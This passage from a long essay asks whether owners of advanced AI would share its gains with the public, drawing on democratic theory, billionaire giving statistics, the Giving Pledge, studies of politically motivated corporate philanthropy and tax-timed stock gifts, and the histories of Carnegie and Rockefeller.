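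The commenter also pointed out that owners depend on other people's cooperation as much as voters do. Almost everything a rich person has is a legal title, which has value only because police and courts will enforce it. If AI systems reliably follow whoever has formal authority, they might strengthen an elected government's control of the army just as much as an owner's control of a factory. So an owner who wanted to ignore tax law might not be able to count on the government to enforce their property rights.

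The essay's author replied that institutions like these rest on people needing each other. Once that need had gone, they would continue for a while from habit, as people gradually found out what they could get away with. Another commenter argued that anyone who wants to overthrow a government today has to recruit many people in secret, and one of them may talk, whereas a person in full control of an AI army would not have to recruit anybody. The first commenter had accepted part of this, and argued that societies would have to turn the informal checks that human soldiers now provide into formal ones.

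Alexander is fairly hopeful about democracies too. In *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, his reply to Laine, he suggests that several companies or countries might have powerful AI, so that no group could become strong enough to overthrow the government. Voters who reject wealth taxes as long as they think capitalism makes them richer might feel differently about immortal, unemployed plutocrats. California's voters rejected such a tax in 2026, but most of them still lived in households with wages. Alexander also suggests that the government ask AI companies to make their systems obey it over the company when the two conflict. This would protect people from owners only if the people could still remove the government.

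Drago and Laine agree that democracy is probably necessary, and they have little hope for people in autocracies. Oman's rulers shared because they feared a revolt, but a state with advanced AI could detect nearly every plot early and put down any uprising with drones. A ruler who shared out of fear could also stop later, a problem Acemoglu and Robinson think giving people the vote solved. Drago and Laine would rather keep people economically useful for as long as possible, by building AI that helps them work instead of replacing them, and eventually give everyone AI of their own. *The benevolence of the butcher* proposes giving each citizen part of a cryptographic key, so that nobody could command the AI without broad consent. Its author admits not knowing how to let millions of people block an order together without letting any one of them paralyse the country.

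Owners might also court the public to beat each other. One theory of Britain's 1867 reform is that the Conservative leader Benjamin Disraeli widened the vote to win the new voters for his party. Acemoglu and Robinson doubt it, since the reform added far more voters in the towns than in the countryside, where the Conservatives were strong, and the party lost the next election. Even if Disraeli had this motive, he courted working men because their votes would count. A rival owner would have the same reason only if ordinary people still had something that could decide the contest.

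Alexander imagines a case where owners might share with people whose work they don't need. Each plutocrat rules a planet and competes with the others to attract subjects, probably by offering them a better life. The plutocrats want people around, much as the ruler in Herd's debate wanted admirers. This competition would give people some bargaining power as long as they were free to leave. But Alexander also allows that the plutocrats might fill their planets with descendants or with people they had designed, and leave everyone else on Earth.

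Acemoglu and Robinson's model implies that if people are going to lose their leverage, they should first use it to get lasting power, such as the vote, instead of payments, because the payments will stop once they are no longer a threat. Laine likewise wants people to secure the state's good behaviour before AI replaces them. But the model assumes that nobody can take the vote away once people have it. France introduced votes for all men in 1848, and two years later a new law took the vote back from 2.8 million of them.

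## How much the very rich give away, and whether the share rises with wealth

Billionaires already have more money than they can spend on themselves, so their giving is a partial test of Wei Dai's version of the abundance view. The share people give away should rise with their wealth if that view is right, and stay flat or fall if the reinvestment argument is right.

The best-known figures come from Forbes, which estimates how much each of the 400 richest Americans has given away. By 2025 they had given $319 billion, or 4.6% of their wealth, according to Graphic Online's *Here is why America's Richest Billionnaires are getting richer, according to Forbes*. ThinkAdvisor's *11 Most Generous Billionaires* (2023) and *10 Most Generous American Billionaires* (2024) reported higher shares for the previous two years.

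| Year | Combined wealth | Given so far | Share given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | about $4.5 trillion | over $250 billion | under 6% |
| 2024 | $5.4 trillion | $287 billion | 5% |
| 2025 | $6.6 trillion | $319 billion | 4.6% |

In its September 2026 list, Forbes estimated the 400's wealth at $8 trillion, up $1.4 trillion in a year, according to CultureMap Austin's *8 Austin billionaires land on Forbes' 2026 list of richest Americans* (2026). To keep the share they had given away at 4.6%, they would have had to give about $67 billion that year, roughly twice the $32 billion they gave the year before. If they gave $32 billion again, the share fell to about 4.2%.

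Most people on the list have given less than the average. In 2025, 40% had given under 1% of their wealth and 74% had given under 5%. Only eleven had given 20% or more. That 74% share was the highest since Forbes began scoring in 2020, when it was 62%, or 247 people, according to Inside Philanthropy's *Forbes' Adjusted Rankings Reveal Swelling Fortunes, Meager Rates of Giving*. Part of the increase came from Forbes scoring more of the list, since it could not score 68 people in 2020, compared with 31 in 2025. Among those scored, the share giving under 5% rose from 74% in 2020 to 80% in 2025.

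### What the Forbes score measures

Forbes divides a person's lifetime gifts by the sum of those gifts and the person's current wealth. By this measure, someone who has given away $20 billion and has $80 billion left has given 20%. Forbes counts money only when it reaches a charity, so it leaves out pledges and money still in the donor's foundation.

This formula can make generous people look less generous when their remaining investments do well. MacKenzie Scott received a large block of Amazon shares when she divorced Jeff Bezos in 2019, and has since given away more than 75% of them, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk, World's Richest Man, Has Donated Just 0.06% of His Fortune*. Yet Forbes's 2025 figure for her was 36%. For example, someone who has 100 shares worth $1 each and gives away 75 of them has given $75. If the price then rises to $5, the remaining 25 shares are worth $125,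 and the formula gives 37.5%. The eBay founder Pierre Omidyar dropped out of Forbes's top category in 2025 because his wealth had grown by $2.4 billion.

The same problem affects the total for all 400. Their gifts between the 2024 and 2025 lists came to about 0.6% of the wealth they started with. If people give away a fraction s of their wealth every year while the rest grows at a rate g, the Forbes share eventually settles at

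s / (s + g).

With s at 0.6%, this is 5.7% if fortunes grow by 10% a year and 2.9% if they grow by 20%. So the share can fall during a stock market boom even if everyone is exactly as generous as before. The decline from 5% to 4.6% is therefore poor evidence that billionaires have become less generous. But their wealth rose by 22% in that year and their giving did not keep pace, which counts against the hope that they become more generous as soon as they get richer. Their giving might still catch up later, because deciding what to do with a new fortune can take years.

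### Large givers and small ones

The investor George Soros has given away 76% of his fortune, according to *George Soros never signed the Giving Pledge* (Lake, 2026). Lynn Schusterman, the widow of an oil and gas billionaire, has given away more than 45% of hers. *'The man who dies rich dies disgraced'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the steel magnate Andrew Carnegie gave away about $350 million over 18 years, or 90% of his fortune, and paid for 2,509 libraries.

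Jeff Bezos has given away a small share of his fortune, about 1.7% over his lifetime as of 2025. In 2026 he gave away $629 million of Amazon stock, less than 0.2% of his $377 billion fortune, according to John (2026), in *Jeff Bezos gave away $629 million in Amazon stock in 2026*. In 2020 he promised to spend $10 billion on the climate by 2030, and his fund had granted about $2.4 billion of that by the autumn of 2026.

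Elon Musk, who is worth about $884 billion, had given away only 0.06% of his fortune, according to IBTimes UK. In October 2026 he promised a share in his rocket company, SpaceX, to every child in America. According to John, SpaceX will issue one share to each child's account and Musk will add one of his own in June 2027. Together the two sets of shares are worth nearly $18 billion, so Musk's part would be about $9 billion, or 1% of his wealth. That would be many times all his earlier giving, but he has not yet transferred any of it.

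With differences this large, a few people determine the average. Warren Buffett alone accounted for a fifth of the $319 billion. The typical member of the list has given between 1% and 5%.

The very richest don't seem to give a larger share than other billionaires. Of the 25 biggest donors in America, 17 have given away more than 10% of their wealth, but among the 12 richest Americans only Buffett has, according to IBTimes UK. Musk has more than 200 times the $3.8 billion needed to make the 2025 list. If people's selfish wants were satisfied somewhere in that range, we would expect the richest to give a larger share.

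Lists of rich people leave out those who gave most of their money away. Someone with $10 billion who gives away 90% drops off the Forbes 400, while someone with the same fortune who gives nothing stays on it. Only 19 of the 50 biggest donors of 2025 were on the list (Fortune, 2026). The twelve richest Americans are, almost by definition, people whose investments have recently soared and who haven't given most of them away. This bias can hide a tendency for the share given away to rise with wealth, but it cannot explain why so many people still on the list have given almost nothing.

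How people got their money may also affect how much they give. ProPakistani (2026) notes that donors who did not found their own fortunes often give more freely. Five of the eleven people in Forbes's top category are women whose fortunes came largely through marriage: Scott, Schusterman, Edythe Broad, Marilyn Simons and Melinda French Gates. This fits Davidson's idea that the people who win a contest differ from everyone else, since someone who spent decades building a company may want to keep it more than a former spouse does. But the evidence is thin. Three of the five are widows, and they may have decided on some of the gifts Forbes credits to them jointly with their husbands.

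### The Giving Pledge

In 2010, Bill and Melinda Gates and Warren Buffett launched the Giving Pledge, a public promise by very rich people to give away at least half their wealth during their lives or when they die. More than 250 individuals, couples and families have signed it, but it is not binding.

The Institute for Policy Studies, a think tank that campaigns for higher taxes on wealth, checked what the signers had done in Institute for Policy Studies' *The Giving Pledge at 15* (2025). Of the 57 American signers from the first year, only one living couple, John and Laura Arnold, had already given away half. They had given $4.76 billion and had $2.93 billion left. Among the 22 American signers who had died, eight had kept the promise, or nine if the eight leave out Chuck Feeney, who gave away his entire $8 billion. The others had fallen short, though the settlement of some estates was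 not finished. (The report's totals for the dead signers' wealth contradict each other, so its counts of people are more reliable than its sums here.)

A living signer who has not yet given half hasn't broken the promise. But keeping it has become harder, because the combined wealth of the 32 original signers who are still billionaires has grown by 283% since 2010, or 166% after inflation. They would have to give another $367 billion to reach half today, which implies that they have given away about 16% of their wealth so far. This is well above the 4.6% for the Forbes 400, but the two numbers are not quite comparable, because the Institute counts a gift when it reaches a foundation and Forbes counts it only when the foundation spends it. The signers may also have been unusually generous already.

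According to Lake, a Giving Pledge spokesperson called the report misleading because it excluded gifts to foundations. That criticism doesn't seem to apply to the main finding, since the Arnolds qualified with money that had mostly gone to their own foundation.

Support for the pledge has weakened since. Only a handful of people signed in 2024 and 2025, The Free Press reported. Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, quietly withdrew in 2024, and Larry Ellison, the founder of Oracle, changed his pledge to allow for profit-making ventures, according to Newser's *Billionaires Are Starting to Cool to the Giving Pledge*. *Peter Thiel is actively convincing billionaires to abandon The Giving Pledge* (Angelo, 2026) describes the investor as urging others to leave. Even before this, the pledge had not spread far. Its signers made up about 14% of American billionaires in 2010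 and almost 13% in 2025.

Soros gave away most of his fortune without signing, while about a quarter of signers have known donations of less than $1 million over ten years, according to Fortune (2025). Some of these signers may give through foundations in ways that are hard to trace. Even so, signing an unenforceable promise seems to reveal little about what a particular person will do.

### Money that waits in foundations

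The original signers had given about $206 billion by 2025, and $164 billion of it went to private foundations. Donors can't spend foundation money on themselves, but they usually keep a say in where it goes and when.

*Gilded Giving 2026* (Collins, DeVaan and colleagues, 2026) covers the 144 American foundations with more than $1 billion in assets. In 2024 the median foundation paid out 5.1% of its assets, barely more than the law requires. Foundations' investments had returned about 7.2% a year over the previous five years. At those rates a foundation grows by 1.7% a year, so many foundations are already accumulating wealth, as Trammell and Patel expect slow-spending foundations to do.

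The pledge signers' own foundations did better. The 44 foundations of the living original signers held a combined $120 billion in 2023 and paid out a median of 9.2% of their assets. With a 7.2% return, a foundation spending at that rate would shrink by about 2.7% a year unless the donor added more.

Collins and colleagues also criticise donor-advised funds. With these, a donor puts money into an account at a charity, takes the tax deduction at once and recommends grants later, with no legal deadline. At four of the largest providers, assets have grown about 64% faster than grants since 2017. But those providers grant almost 15% of their assets a year, or $1 for every $6.84 they hold, which is nearly three times the rate of the big foundations. The money eventually reaches charities, but more slowly than the size of the original gifts would suggest.

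### Are billionaires less generous than ordinary households?

Wealth is usually many times larger than a year's income, so it is unfair to compare a billionaire who gives 0.2% of their wealth with a family that gives 2% of its income, as people often do. Someone with $1 billion invested at 7% earns $70 million a year. If they gave away 2% of that income, like the average American in Alexander's figures, the gift would be only 0.14% of their wealth.

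Individual Americans gave $392 billion in 2024, according to the Institute for Policy Studies. American households owned roughly $160 trillion at the time, so they gave away about 0.25% of their wealth in a year. The Forbes 400 gave about 0.6% of theirs, more than twice the national average, though the share Bezos gave in 2026 was below that average. The economist Gabriel Zucman estimated that the ten richest Americans gave an average of 0.94% of their net worth in 2018, but three of them gave 0.0%, as Business Insider reported.

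The share of income that billionaires give away depends on what counts as income. If they earn a steady 7% a year on their wealth, giving away 0.6% of that wealth amounts to almost 9% of their income, several times the share ordinary households give. But the wealth of the Forbes 400 grew by $1.2 trillion between the 2024 and 2025 lists. If those gains count as income, their $32 billion in gifts was only 2.6% of what they gained before giving, close to the share ordinary households give.

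Neither comparison measures sacrifice. A family that gives away $1,200 has to go without something, while Bezos could give away many times $629 million without changing how he lives. Tax deductions also return up to 73 cents of each dollar given to the richest donors, according to Collins and colleagues, and much less to most families. If giving depended mainly on how little it costs the donor, billionaires would be much further ahead than they are.

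### Experiments on rich people

Experiments avoid some of these accounting problems, because researchers can give rich and poor people the same amount of money. In *Giving behavior of millionaires* (2015), Smeets, Bauer and Gneezy recruited clients of a Dutch bank who had at least €1 million in their accounts. Each millionaire divided €100 with another person. When that person had a low income and had to accept whatever was offered, the millionaires gave away about 71% on average. In a review of more than a hundred such experiments, mostly with students, Christoph Engel had found an average of about 28%.

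The millionaires gave less when the other person could reject the offer and leave both of them with nothing, which counts against the view that people share only with those who can hurt them. The result fits the abundance view, since €100 means almost nothing to a millionaire and they gave most of it away. But the experiment is limited because giving up €71 is very different from giving up 71% of a fortune. Many of the people who have given less than 1% of their fortunes to charity would probably have been just as generous with the €100.

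Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Stoop tested people who did not know they were in a study. In *Higher socioeconomic status does not predict decreased prosocial behavior in a field experiment* (2021), they deliberately misdelivered envelopes to expensive and cheap homes in a Dutch city. Each envelope visibly contained either cash or a payment card that was useless to the finder. Rich households returned substantially more of the envelopes.

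In an earlier version of the paper, the researchers estimated that the difference between rich and poor people disappeared after they allowed for how badly poor people needed the money and for the other pressures of poverty. By that estimate, rich and poor people cared about strangers equally, and honesty was easier for the rich. The abundance view relies on this mechanism, but here it appeared in a situation where doing the right thing took only a walk to a postbox.

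In *The Distributional Preferences of an Elite* (2015), Fisman and colleagues studied students at Yale Law School, many of whom go on to powerful jobs. The students repeatedly divided money between themselves and an anonymous person. In some rounds, giving up a dollar gave the other person more than a dollar, and in others it gave them less. This let the researchers separate selfishness from willingness to accept a more unequal result in order to make the total larger. About 80% of the law students leaned towards the larger total, compared with about half of a broad sample of Americans. The students were also more selfish than that sample.

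An owner of advanced technology who prefers a larger total would give generously when a gift does more good than it costs, and hold back when the money would grow faster if they kept it. They could therefore put off giving for a very long time with a clear conscience.

The most famous paper on the other side is *Higher social class predicts increased unethical behavior* (2012), by Paul Piff and colleagues. In two of its seven studies, observers at junctions in the San Francisco Bay Area found that drivers of expensive cars were more likely to cut in front of other cars (274 vehicles observed) and of a pedestrian (152 vehicles observed). In other studies, people of higher social class took more sweets meant for children and were more willing to lie in a negotiation.

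Later work has cast doubt on these results. Gregory Francis, a psychologist, pointed out that seven small studies were unlikely all to succeed even if the effect was real, which suggests that unsuccessful ones went unpublished. Attempts to repeat parts of the work have had mixed results. *A Large Scale Test of the Effect of Social Class on Prosocial Behavior* (Korndörfer, Egloff and Schmukle, 2015) used large surveys from several countries and mostly found the opposite. Higher-class people were more likely to give to charity and gave a larger percentage of their income. An expensive car is also a poor measure of wealth, and hardly any of the people in either set of studies were nearly as rich as the owners of a powerful new technology would be.

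### What rich people think of redistribution

Someone might give little to charity because they think governments should do the sharing. For *Democracy and the Policy Preferences of Wealthy Americans* (2013), Page, Bartels and Seawright interviewed 83 people around Chicago with a median wealth of $7.5 million. Only 17% wanted the government to redistribute wealth through heavy taxes on the rich, compared with 52% of the public. Only 35% thought it should spend whatever was necessary to give all children really good public schools, compared with 87% of the public. So most of these people did not want the government to share on their behalf. However, the sample was small and came from one city, and few of those interviewed had made their money in technology.

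Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra surveyed more than 600 founders and chief executives of technology companies for *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites* (2019). Most of them supported higher taxes on the rich and government programmes for the poor, much as ordinary Democrats do. But they strongly opposed regulating businesses, and most wanted labour unions to have less influence.

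If these founders meant what they said, they would be content to share money but much less willing to share control. That would lead towards Hadshar's country, where people live comfortably but have no say. However, their survey answers committed them to nothing, and they could support a tax knowing it was unlikely to pass. When California's wealth tax had a real chance of passing, billionaires spent money to defeat it.

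### Giving at the end of life

Figures for living billionaires leave out what they will give away when they die. Warren Buffett died on 1 December 2026 with about $157.5 billion, having already given away at least $66 billion (Hanson 2026, *What will happen to Warren Buffett's fortune?*). On the day before his death, Forbes's formula would have put the share of his fortune given away at about 30%. If his children carry out his plan, the final share will be over 99%.

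Even then, it will be some time before charities receive all the money. Buffett's remaining shares are to go to four family foundations by the end of 2034, but that deadline doesn't cover spending the money. In 2010 he wanted everything spent within ten years of his estate being settled. Similarly, the estate of Paul Allen, a founder of Microsoft, paid out a $3.1 billion bequest seven years after his death, according to Fortune's *American giving hit $617 billion in 2025* (2026).

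We can't assume that most billionaires will do what Buffett did. Even among the pledge signers, who publicly promised to give away half their wealth, most of those who have died had not done so. Death does at least force owners to leave their money to somebody, but an owner whose technology greatly extended human life might put that decision off for centuries.

We also don't know how people would behave with fortunes much larger than any that exist now. Perhaps selfish wants run out, but only beyond $884 billion. Or perhaps founders keep their shares for the control they bring, in which case more wealth wouldn't make them more willing to give those shares up. If the 400 richest Americans became a hundred times richer and gave away the same share of their wealth each year as they did in 2025, they would give about $3.2 trillion a year. Divided equally among everyone alive, that is about $400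 each, which would matter a great deal to the poorest people in the world but would not replace a lost wage in a rich country.

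## What charitable giving buys for the giver

Poor people would welcome $400 whatever the donors' motives. The motive matters for predicting whether the giving would last once the donors no longer needed anyone's goodwill. Asking donors why they give doesn't help much, since nearly all of them say they want to do good. Their gifts may be more informative:

| | A donor who wants reputation or protection | A donor who wants to help |
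|---|---|---|
| Timing | Gives when in trouble, or when officials are about to decide something | Gives when people need it, or when the donor can afford it |
| Recipients | Chooses causes that matter to people with power over the donor | Chooses whoever would benefit most |
| Publicity | Makes sure the right people hear about it | Doesn't mind either way, except to encourage others |
| Size | Gives enough to impress | Gives as much as the recipients can use |

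Most of these signs are ambiguous. A donor who wants praise may fund an excellent charity because success brings more praise, and a sincere donor may put their name on a hospital hoping that other rich people will copy them. The timing of a gift is more useful, especially if the donor's possible gain changes while the recipients' needs stay the same.

### Gifts that follow committee seats

Committee seats in the US Congress provide such a test. When the representative for San Bernardino joins the Financial Services Committee, a food bank there does not become more deserving, but a bank may have more reason to donate to it. Representatives like to claim credit for charities in their districts, so a gift to the food bank is also a favour to the representative.

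Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2020), in *Tax-Exempt Lobbying*, studied 324 foundations of large American companies from 1998 to 2014. They used each company's lobbying reports to find the issues it cared about most, then counted how many of those issues came before the committees of each district's representative. In 2010, for example, while Walmart was fighting Visa and Mastercard over card fees, the Walmart Foundation gave $6,000 to a charity named after Joe Baca, a congressman on the Financial Services Committee.

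A single case like this proves little, and companies may like giving in districts where they have staff. So Bertrand and colleagues compared each foundation's gifts to the same district over time. They also allowed for changes that made a district more attractive to every foundation, or made one foundation more generous everywhere. Gifts still rose when the representative covered more of the company's issues. They fell by roughly 5% when a representative was about to leave Congress, and recovered as the replacement gained seniority. Campaign contributions followed the same pattern.

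The researchers also found that charities with a member of Congress on the board were more than four times as likely to get a grant from a company foundation as similar charities without one. This comparison is less convincing, because politicians may join the boards of charities that are good at raising money. But even when the researchers followed the same company and charity over time, each extra issue that the charity's politician covered raised the chance of a grant by about 3.5%.

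One estimate of how much company giving is political compares it with contributions from companies' political action committees, which fund candidates. When the number of relevant issues rose by 1%, campaign contributions rose by about 0.637% and charitable gifts by about 0.040%. If campaign contributions are entirely political, and politically motivated charity responds to committee seats just as strongly, then charitable gifts would also have risen by 0.637% had they all been political. The political share of charity is therefore 0.040 / 0.637, or 6.3%, under those assumptions.

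The 6.3% estimate for the political share of corporate giving has a margin of error from 2.7% to 10.4%, and a less strict comparison gives 15.9%. The estimate also assumes that a committee seat makes charitable giving and campaign contributions more useful to the same degree. If a seat helps campaign contributions twice as much, the political share doubles to 12.6%. If 6.3% is right, American companies spent about $1.13 billion on political charity in 2014, two and a half times what their political action committees gave.

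The other 94% wasn't necessarily altruistic. The method detects only giving that changes with seats in Congress, so it misses gifts meant to please a mayor, a regulator or the public. Companies also give to attract customers and staff, and some executives spend shareholders' money on causes they like.

### Charities that make the donor's argument

Companies can also use charitable gifts to influence regulators. US agencies must publish most proposed rules and consider public comments before finalising them. A regulator expects a bank to oppose a costly banking rule, but may pay more attention if a charity for poor families opposes it too.

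In *Hall of Mirrors* (2021), Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues matched comments on government rules submitted between 2003 and 2016 with grants from company foundations. A charity was 76% more likely to comment on the same rule as a company if the company had given it money that year or the year before. This figure compares each company and charity with their own behaviour at other times, so shared interests alone, such as health companies and the health charities they fund both commenting on health rules, don't explain it. In the strictest comparison, the increase was 46%, and gifts made the year after a comment had no such association.

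After a gift, the charity's comments also used language slightly closer to the company's. For the same company and charity, the change was about 6% of a standard deviation and of borderline statistical significance. Gifts were more strongly linked to the agencies' responses. When a recent grantee had commented too, the agency's discussion of the final rule was 16% of a standard deviation closer to the company's comment, and agencies that name commenters cited the company about 33% more often. Accounting for the company's spending on lobbying the agency did not change these results.

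In 2010 Bank of America gave $150,000 to the Greenlining Institute, which campaigns for affordable credit for poor and minority families. The next year both objected to parts of a rule on mortgage lending, arguing that large down payments would prevent people from buying homes. Greenlining may well have believed this before it got the money. Bertrand and colleagues don't allege deception here, and they accept that a company might fund charities that already agree with it so that those charities can afford to speak up. Even then, a regulator who doesn't know about the grant will think the charity's comment is more independent than it is.

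Other cases look worse. An association of children's dentists had called soft drinks "a significant factor" in tooth decay. After the Coca-Cola Foundation gave it $1 million, the association started describing the evidence as "unclear". The chemical company Monsanto funded groups to defend its weedkiller, and one of its executives wrote that "the key will be keeping Monsanto in the background".

These cases weaken secrecy as a sign of altruism, because a donor who isn't seeking applause may still be paying for an ally, and the ally will seem independent only if the public doesn't know about the gift. A gift is good evidence of concern for others only if it is secret from everyone who could return the favour, including the recipient.

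### What a tax deduction is worth

Giving can lower a person's taxes. Suppose a founder has shares worth $100 million that originally cost almost nothing, and pays 40% tax on income and 20% on capital gains (round numbers, not current US rates). If the founder sells the shares, $80 million is left after tax. If the founder gives them to charity, no capital gains tax is due, and deducting $100 million from taxable income saves $40 million. The charity gets $100 million in shares, and the founder ends up with only $40 million less than from a sale.

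The deduction makes the gift much cheaper, but the founder would still be richer without giving. It helps the very richest founders less than this example suggests, because many of them have little taxable income compared with their wealth. US law caps the deduction for shares given to a donor's own foundation at 20% of income a year, though the donor can carry the excess forward for five years. A founder who gave $100 million and had an income of $10 million a year could deduct only $12 million over six years, which would save $4.8 million in tax.

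But a gift can be profitable if the shares are overpriced, because the deduction depends on the price on the day of the gift. If the founder knows that the price is about to fall by more than half, the $40 million tax saving is worth more than the founder could get by selling after the fall.

Yermack (2008), in *Deductio ad absurdum*, looked for this kind of timing in 150 gifts of company stock, each worth at least $1 million, that 89 chairmen and chief executives made to their own family foundations. Insider-trading law would often have stopped them from selling the stock at those times, but regulators had apparently never charged anybody over the timing of a gift. On average, the company's share price rose before the gift, peaked on the day it was made and then fell by about 3% relative to the market. Eighteen gifts came in the week after an earnings announcement, and 15 of those followed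 news that had raised the share price. Only five came in the week before an announcement, and in four of those cases the price fell after the news.

Some executives may have used inside information. Others may have backdated the gift after seeing what the price did, since outside December the timing looked better the longer they took to report it. Prices fell relative to the market after about 60% of the gifts and rose after about 40%. Yermack takes the difference as a sign that about one gift in five was deliberately timed. He estimates that good timing was worth about $150,000 to each of those donors on a typical gift of $3 million.

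That is far too little to explain why they gave $3 million. The study shows that some donors were dishonest or at least opportunistic about tax, but they could still have cared about the cause. The same data include better evidence of their priorities. For every dollar of stock that executives gave to charities and other outsiders in large gifts, they transferred almost five to their own families.

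In *Insider Giving* (2021), Avci, Schipani and colleagues found similar timing in more than 9,000 gifts by large shareholders, worth about $50 billion, between 1986 and 2020. Share prices rose by an abnormal 6% in the year before a gift and fell by 4% in the year after. They think this is mainly because executives pass information to big investors, and less because of backdating.

Avci and colleagues' most striking example is a Kodak director who gave away 3 million shares in July 2020, when hopes of a government contract had briefly raised the price from $2 to as much as $60. They calculate that the gift, nominally worth $112 million, could have saved the director about $50 million in income tax and $21 million in capital gains tax. A few days later the price was $6, and the shares would have sold for $18 million. They don't claim to know whether the director did anything wrong, and limits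 on deductions could make the real saving smaller.

Since April 2023, US insiders have had to report gifts of stock within two business days, according to the National Law Review. Before that, they could sometimes wait more than a year. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Insider Trading After the 2022 Rule 10b5-1 Amendment* (2025) reports that the suspicious peak in share prices around gifts has since disappeared, especially for large gifts. This suggests backdating was more important than Avci and colleagues thought, although fear of scrutiny could also have discouraged insiders from using inside information. If insiders also gave much less after the change, that would be better evidence that they had been giving partly for the tax advantage.

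### Giving shares away and keeping the votes

A foundation can also let the donor keep control. Suppose the founder's $100 million of shares are 10% of the company. Selling them means losing 10% of the votes. If the founder gives them to a family foundation and serves as its trustee, the founder still decides how to vote them. Even if the foundation meets the 5% payout rule by selling 5% of its shares every year, the founder will control about 6% of the company's votes after ten years. If the foundation pays its grants from dividends or other money, the founder will keep the full 10%.

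The median foundation in Yermack's sample had 58% of its assets in the donor's own company. Concentrating money meant for charity in one company is risky, but it helps the donor keep votes. However, a foundation faces legal penalties if it holds 20% or more of a company's votes.

Some owners have given whole companies to nonprofits. NCRP's *Is donating your company to a foundation or nonprofit a desirable trend?* (2023) describes how the conservative donor Barre Seid gave a company worth $1.6 billion to the Marble Freedom Trust, a nonprofit that can take part in politics. The article says such donors avoid virtually all tax on their fortunes and questions whether people who already have so much political influence should gain more this way. Gifts like Seid's are very large, and they can also increase the power of the donor's political side.

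### What Carnegie and Rockefeller bought

Contemporaries accused Andrew Carnegie and the oil magnate John D. Rockefeller of giving to improve their reputations. In 1892 Carnegie's company broke a strike at its Homestead steelworks, and about ten people died in a battle between strikers and hired guards. When he later paid for libraries, some steelworkers said they would have preferred higher wages, and asked what use a library was to a man who worked twelve hours a day. Carnegie argued that a rich man could spend the money for workers better than they would themselves.

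Rockefeller asked Congress in 1910 to charter a foundation, while the government was suing to break up his company, Standard Oil. Attorney General George Wickersham objected that the government should not help preserve a fortune while fighting its source in court. Theodore Roosevelt said that no amount of charity could make up for the way Rockefeller had acquired his money. Rockefeller's advisers offered to cap the foundation's size and let a group of public officials and university presidents veto its trustees. Congress still refused, and in 1913 New York State granted a charter without those conditions.

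Carnegie and Rockefeller had both shown an interest in giving long before they needed better reputations, although the timing of their giving looks suspicious. In 1868, aged 33, Carnegie wrote a private note promising to live on $50,000 a year and spend the rest on good causes. He planned to leave business within two years but stayed for more than thirty. Rockefeller's account book shows that he gave away about 6% of his wages in his first job as a clerk. Nobody was investigating him then, and his gifts were too small to impress anyone influential.

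If Rockefeller was trying to buy political protection with his giving, he failed. The Supreme Court ordered the breakup of Standard Oil in 1911. In 1914, guards and militia attacked a camp of striking miners at Ludlow, Colorado, where the Rockefellers controlled the mining company, and about twenty people died, including eleven children. The Rockefeller Foundation soon hired an expert to study labour relations. Government-appointed investigators suspected the foundation of working for the family business, and their inquiry damaged its reputation. Over a longer period, both men gained much more from their giving, because most people now associate their names with libraries, universities and medical research.

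Rockefeller's money did a great deal of good, whatever his motives. In 1909 he gave $1 million to fight hookworm, a parasite that infected about 40% of schoolchildren in the American South and made them anaemic and tired. Bleakley (2007) found that school attendance and literacy rose most in the worst-affected places, and that children who escaped infection earned more as adults. Scientists at the Rockefeller Foundation later developed a vaccine against yellow fever.

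A donor who wants to be admired has a reason to fund things that work, since curing a disease brings more credit than a failed programme. Once the money belongs to a foundation, the doctors and scientists who spend it also have their own goals. So a selfish gift can do as much good as a generous one, as long as the donor needs admiration from people who can tell whether it worked. A donor who needs only a legislator's goodwill has much less reason to care whether the gift works.

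### Philanthropy as unaccountable power

The Stanford political theorist Rob Reich tells the story of Rockefeller's charter in *Just Giving* (2018), and thinks the critics had a point regardless of Rockefeller's motives. A large foundation uses private money to shape public life, for example by deciding what kinds of schools a city tries. Parents who dislike the result can't vote the donor out or take their business elsewhere, as they could with a company. The foundation can also keep following the donor's instructions indefinitely after the donor dies.

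Reich also objects to the tax deduction. In the earlier example, the public gave up $40 million in income tax on a $100 million gift, but only the founder chose what to support. The subsidy is also larger for rich people, because a deduction saves more for someone in a higher tax bracket, and many ordinary donors get none.

Defenders of philanthropy reply that donors would otherwise probably spend the money on themselves or leave it to their children, and voters would have no say over that either. Governments also neglect people who can't vote for them, such as foreigners and future generations. Beth Breeze, who studies donors, argues in *In Defence of Philanthropy* (2021) that constant suspicion may lead rich people to give less. Reich accepts part of this case. He thinks foundations can be good for democracy if they try risky, slow experiments that politicians and companies avoid, and let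 the public decide whether to adopt the ones that succeed.

I find this last defence the most persuasive for foundations as they are now, but it depends on a government rich and independent enough to reject a donor's idea. It also helps to have many donors who disagree with each other. If a few owners had far more money than the state, their experiments would become policy.

### How much of giving is self-interested?

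The best estimate, 6.3%, covers only companies and one political motive. The findings about regulators can't be added to it. The average company gave about 8% of its charitable money to nonprofits that commented on the same rules as the company, but many of those nonprofits would have received grants anyway. This suggests that at least a few per cent of company giving is political, but nobody has established an upper limit on how much is self-interested in some way.

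These numbers suggest that a company that no longer needed favours from Congress might reduce its giving by only about a sixteenth. It would reduce its giving much further if it also stopped needing the goodwill of customers and employees. The earlier model of a protective gift, in which an owner whom nobody can tax gives nothing, describes only the giving that depends on such needs.

The evidence is weaker for individuals. The studies of well-timed gifts measure how people exploited the tax rules after deciding to give, and those people usually gained little compared with what they gave. Nobody has studied billionaires' giving the way Bertrand and colleagues studied corporate giving and committee seats, partly because an individual's interests are harder to list than a company's lobbying issues.

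Reputation and tax can't explain every large gift. Chuck Feeney, the Giving Pledge signer who gave away his whole fortune, secretly transferred most of it to a foundation in 1984 and hid his role from the public until 1997. Many of the organisations he supported didn't know where the money came from. He based the foundation in Bermuda to avoid disclosure, and so gave up the tax deduction. Feeney may have been very unusual, but it's hard to know, because donors who stay secret don't appear in any figures.

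## Who received the gains from earlier technologies

Bradbury expected owners to spread the benefits of a technology simply because selling widely is profitable. Many earlier technologies spread for similar reasons, so we can check how much of the benefit went to people other than the owners and how long those people waited for it.

Suppose a new machine cuts the cost of making a shirt from $10 to $6. The technology creates a surplus, or total benefit, of $4 a shirt. If the price falls only to $9, the owner keeps $3 and the customer gets $1. If rivals copy the machine and push the price down to $6, the customer gets all $4. Workers might also be able to demand part of the surplus, and none of these outcomes depends on how kind the owner is.

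### How much innovators keep

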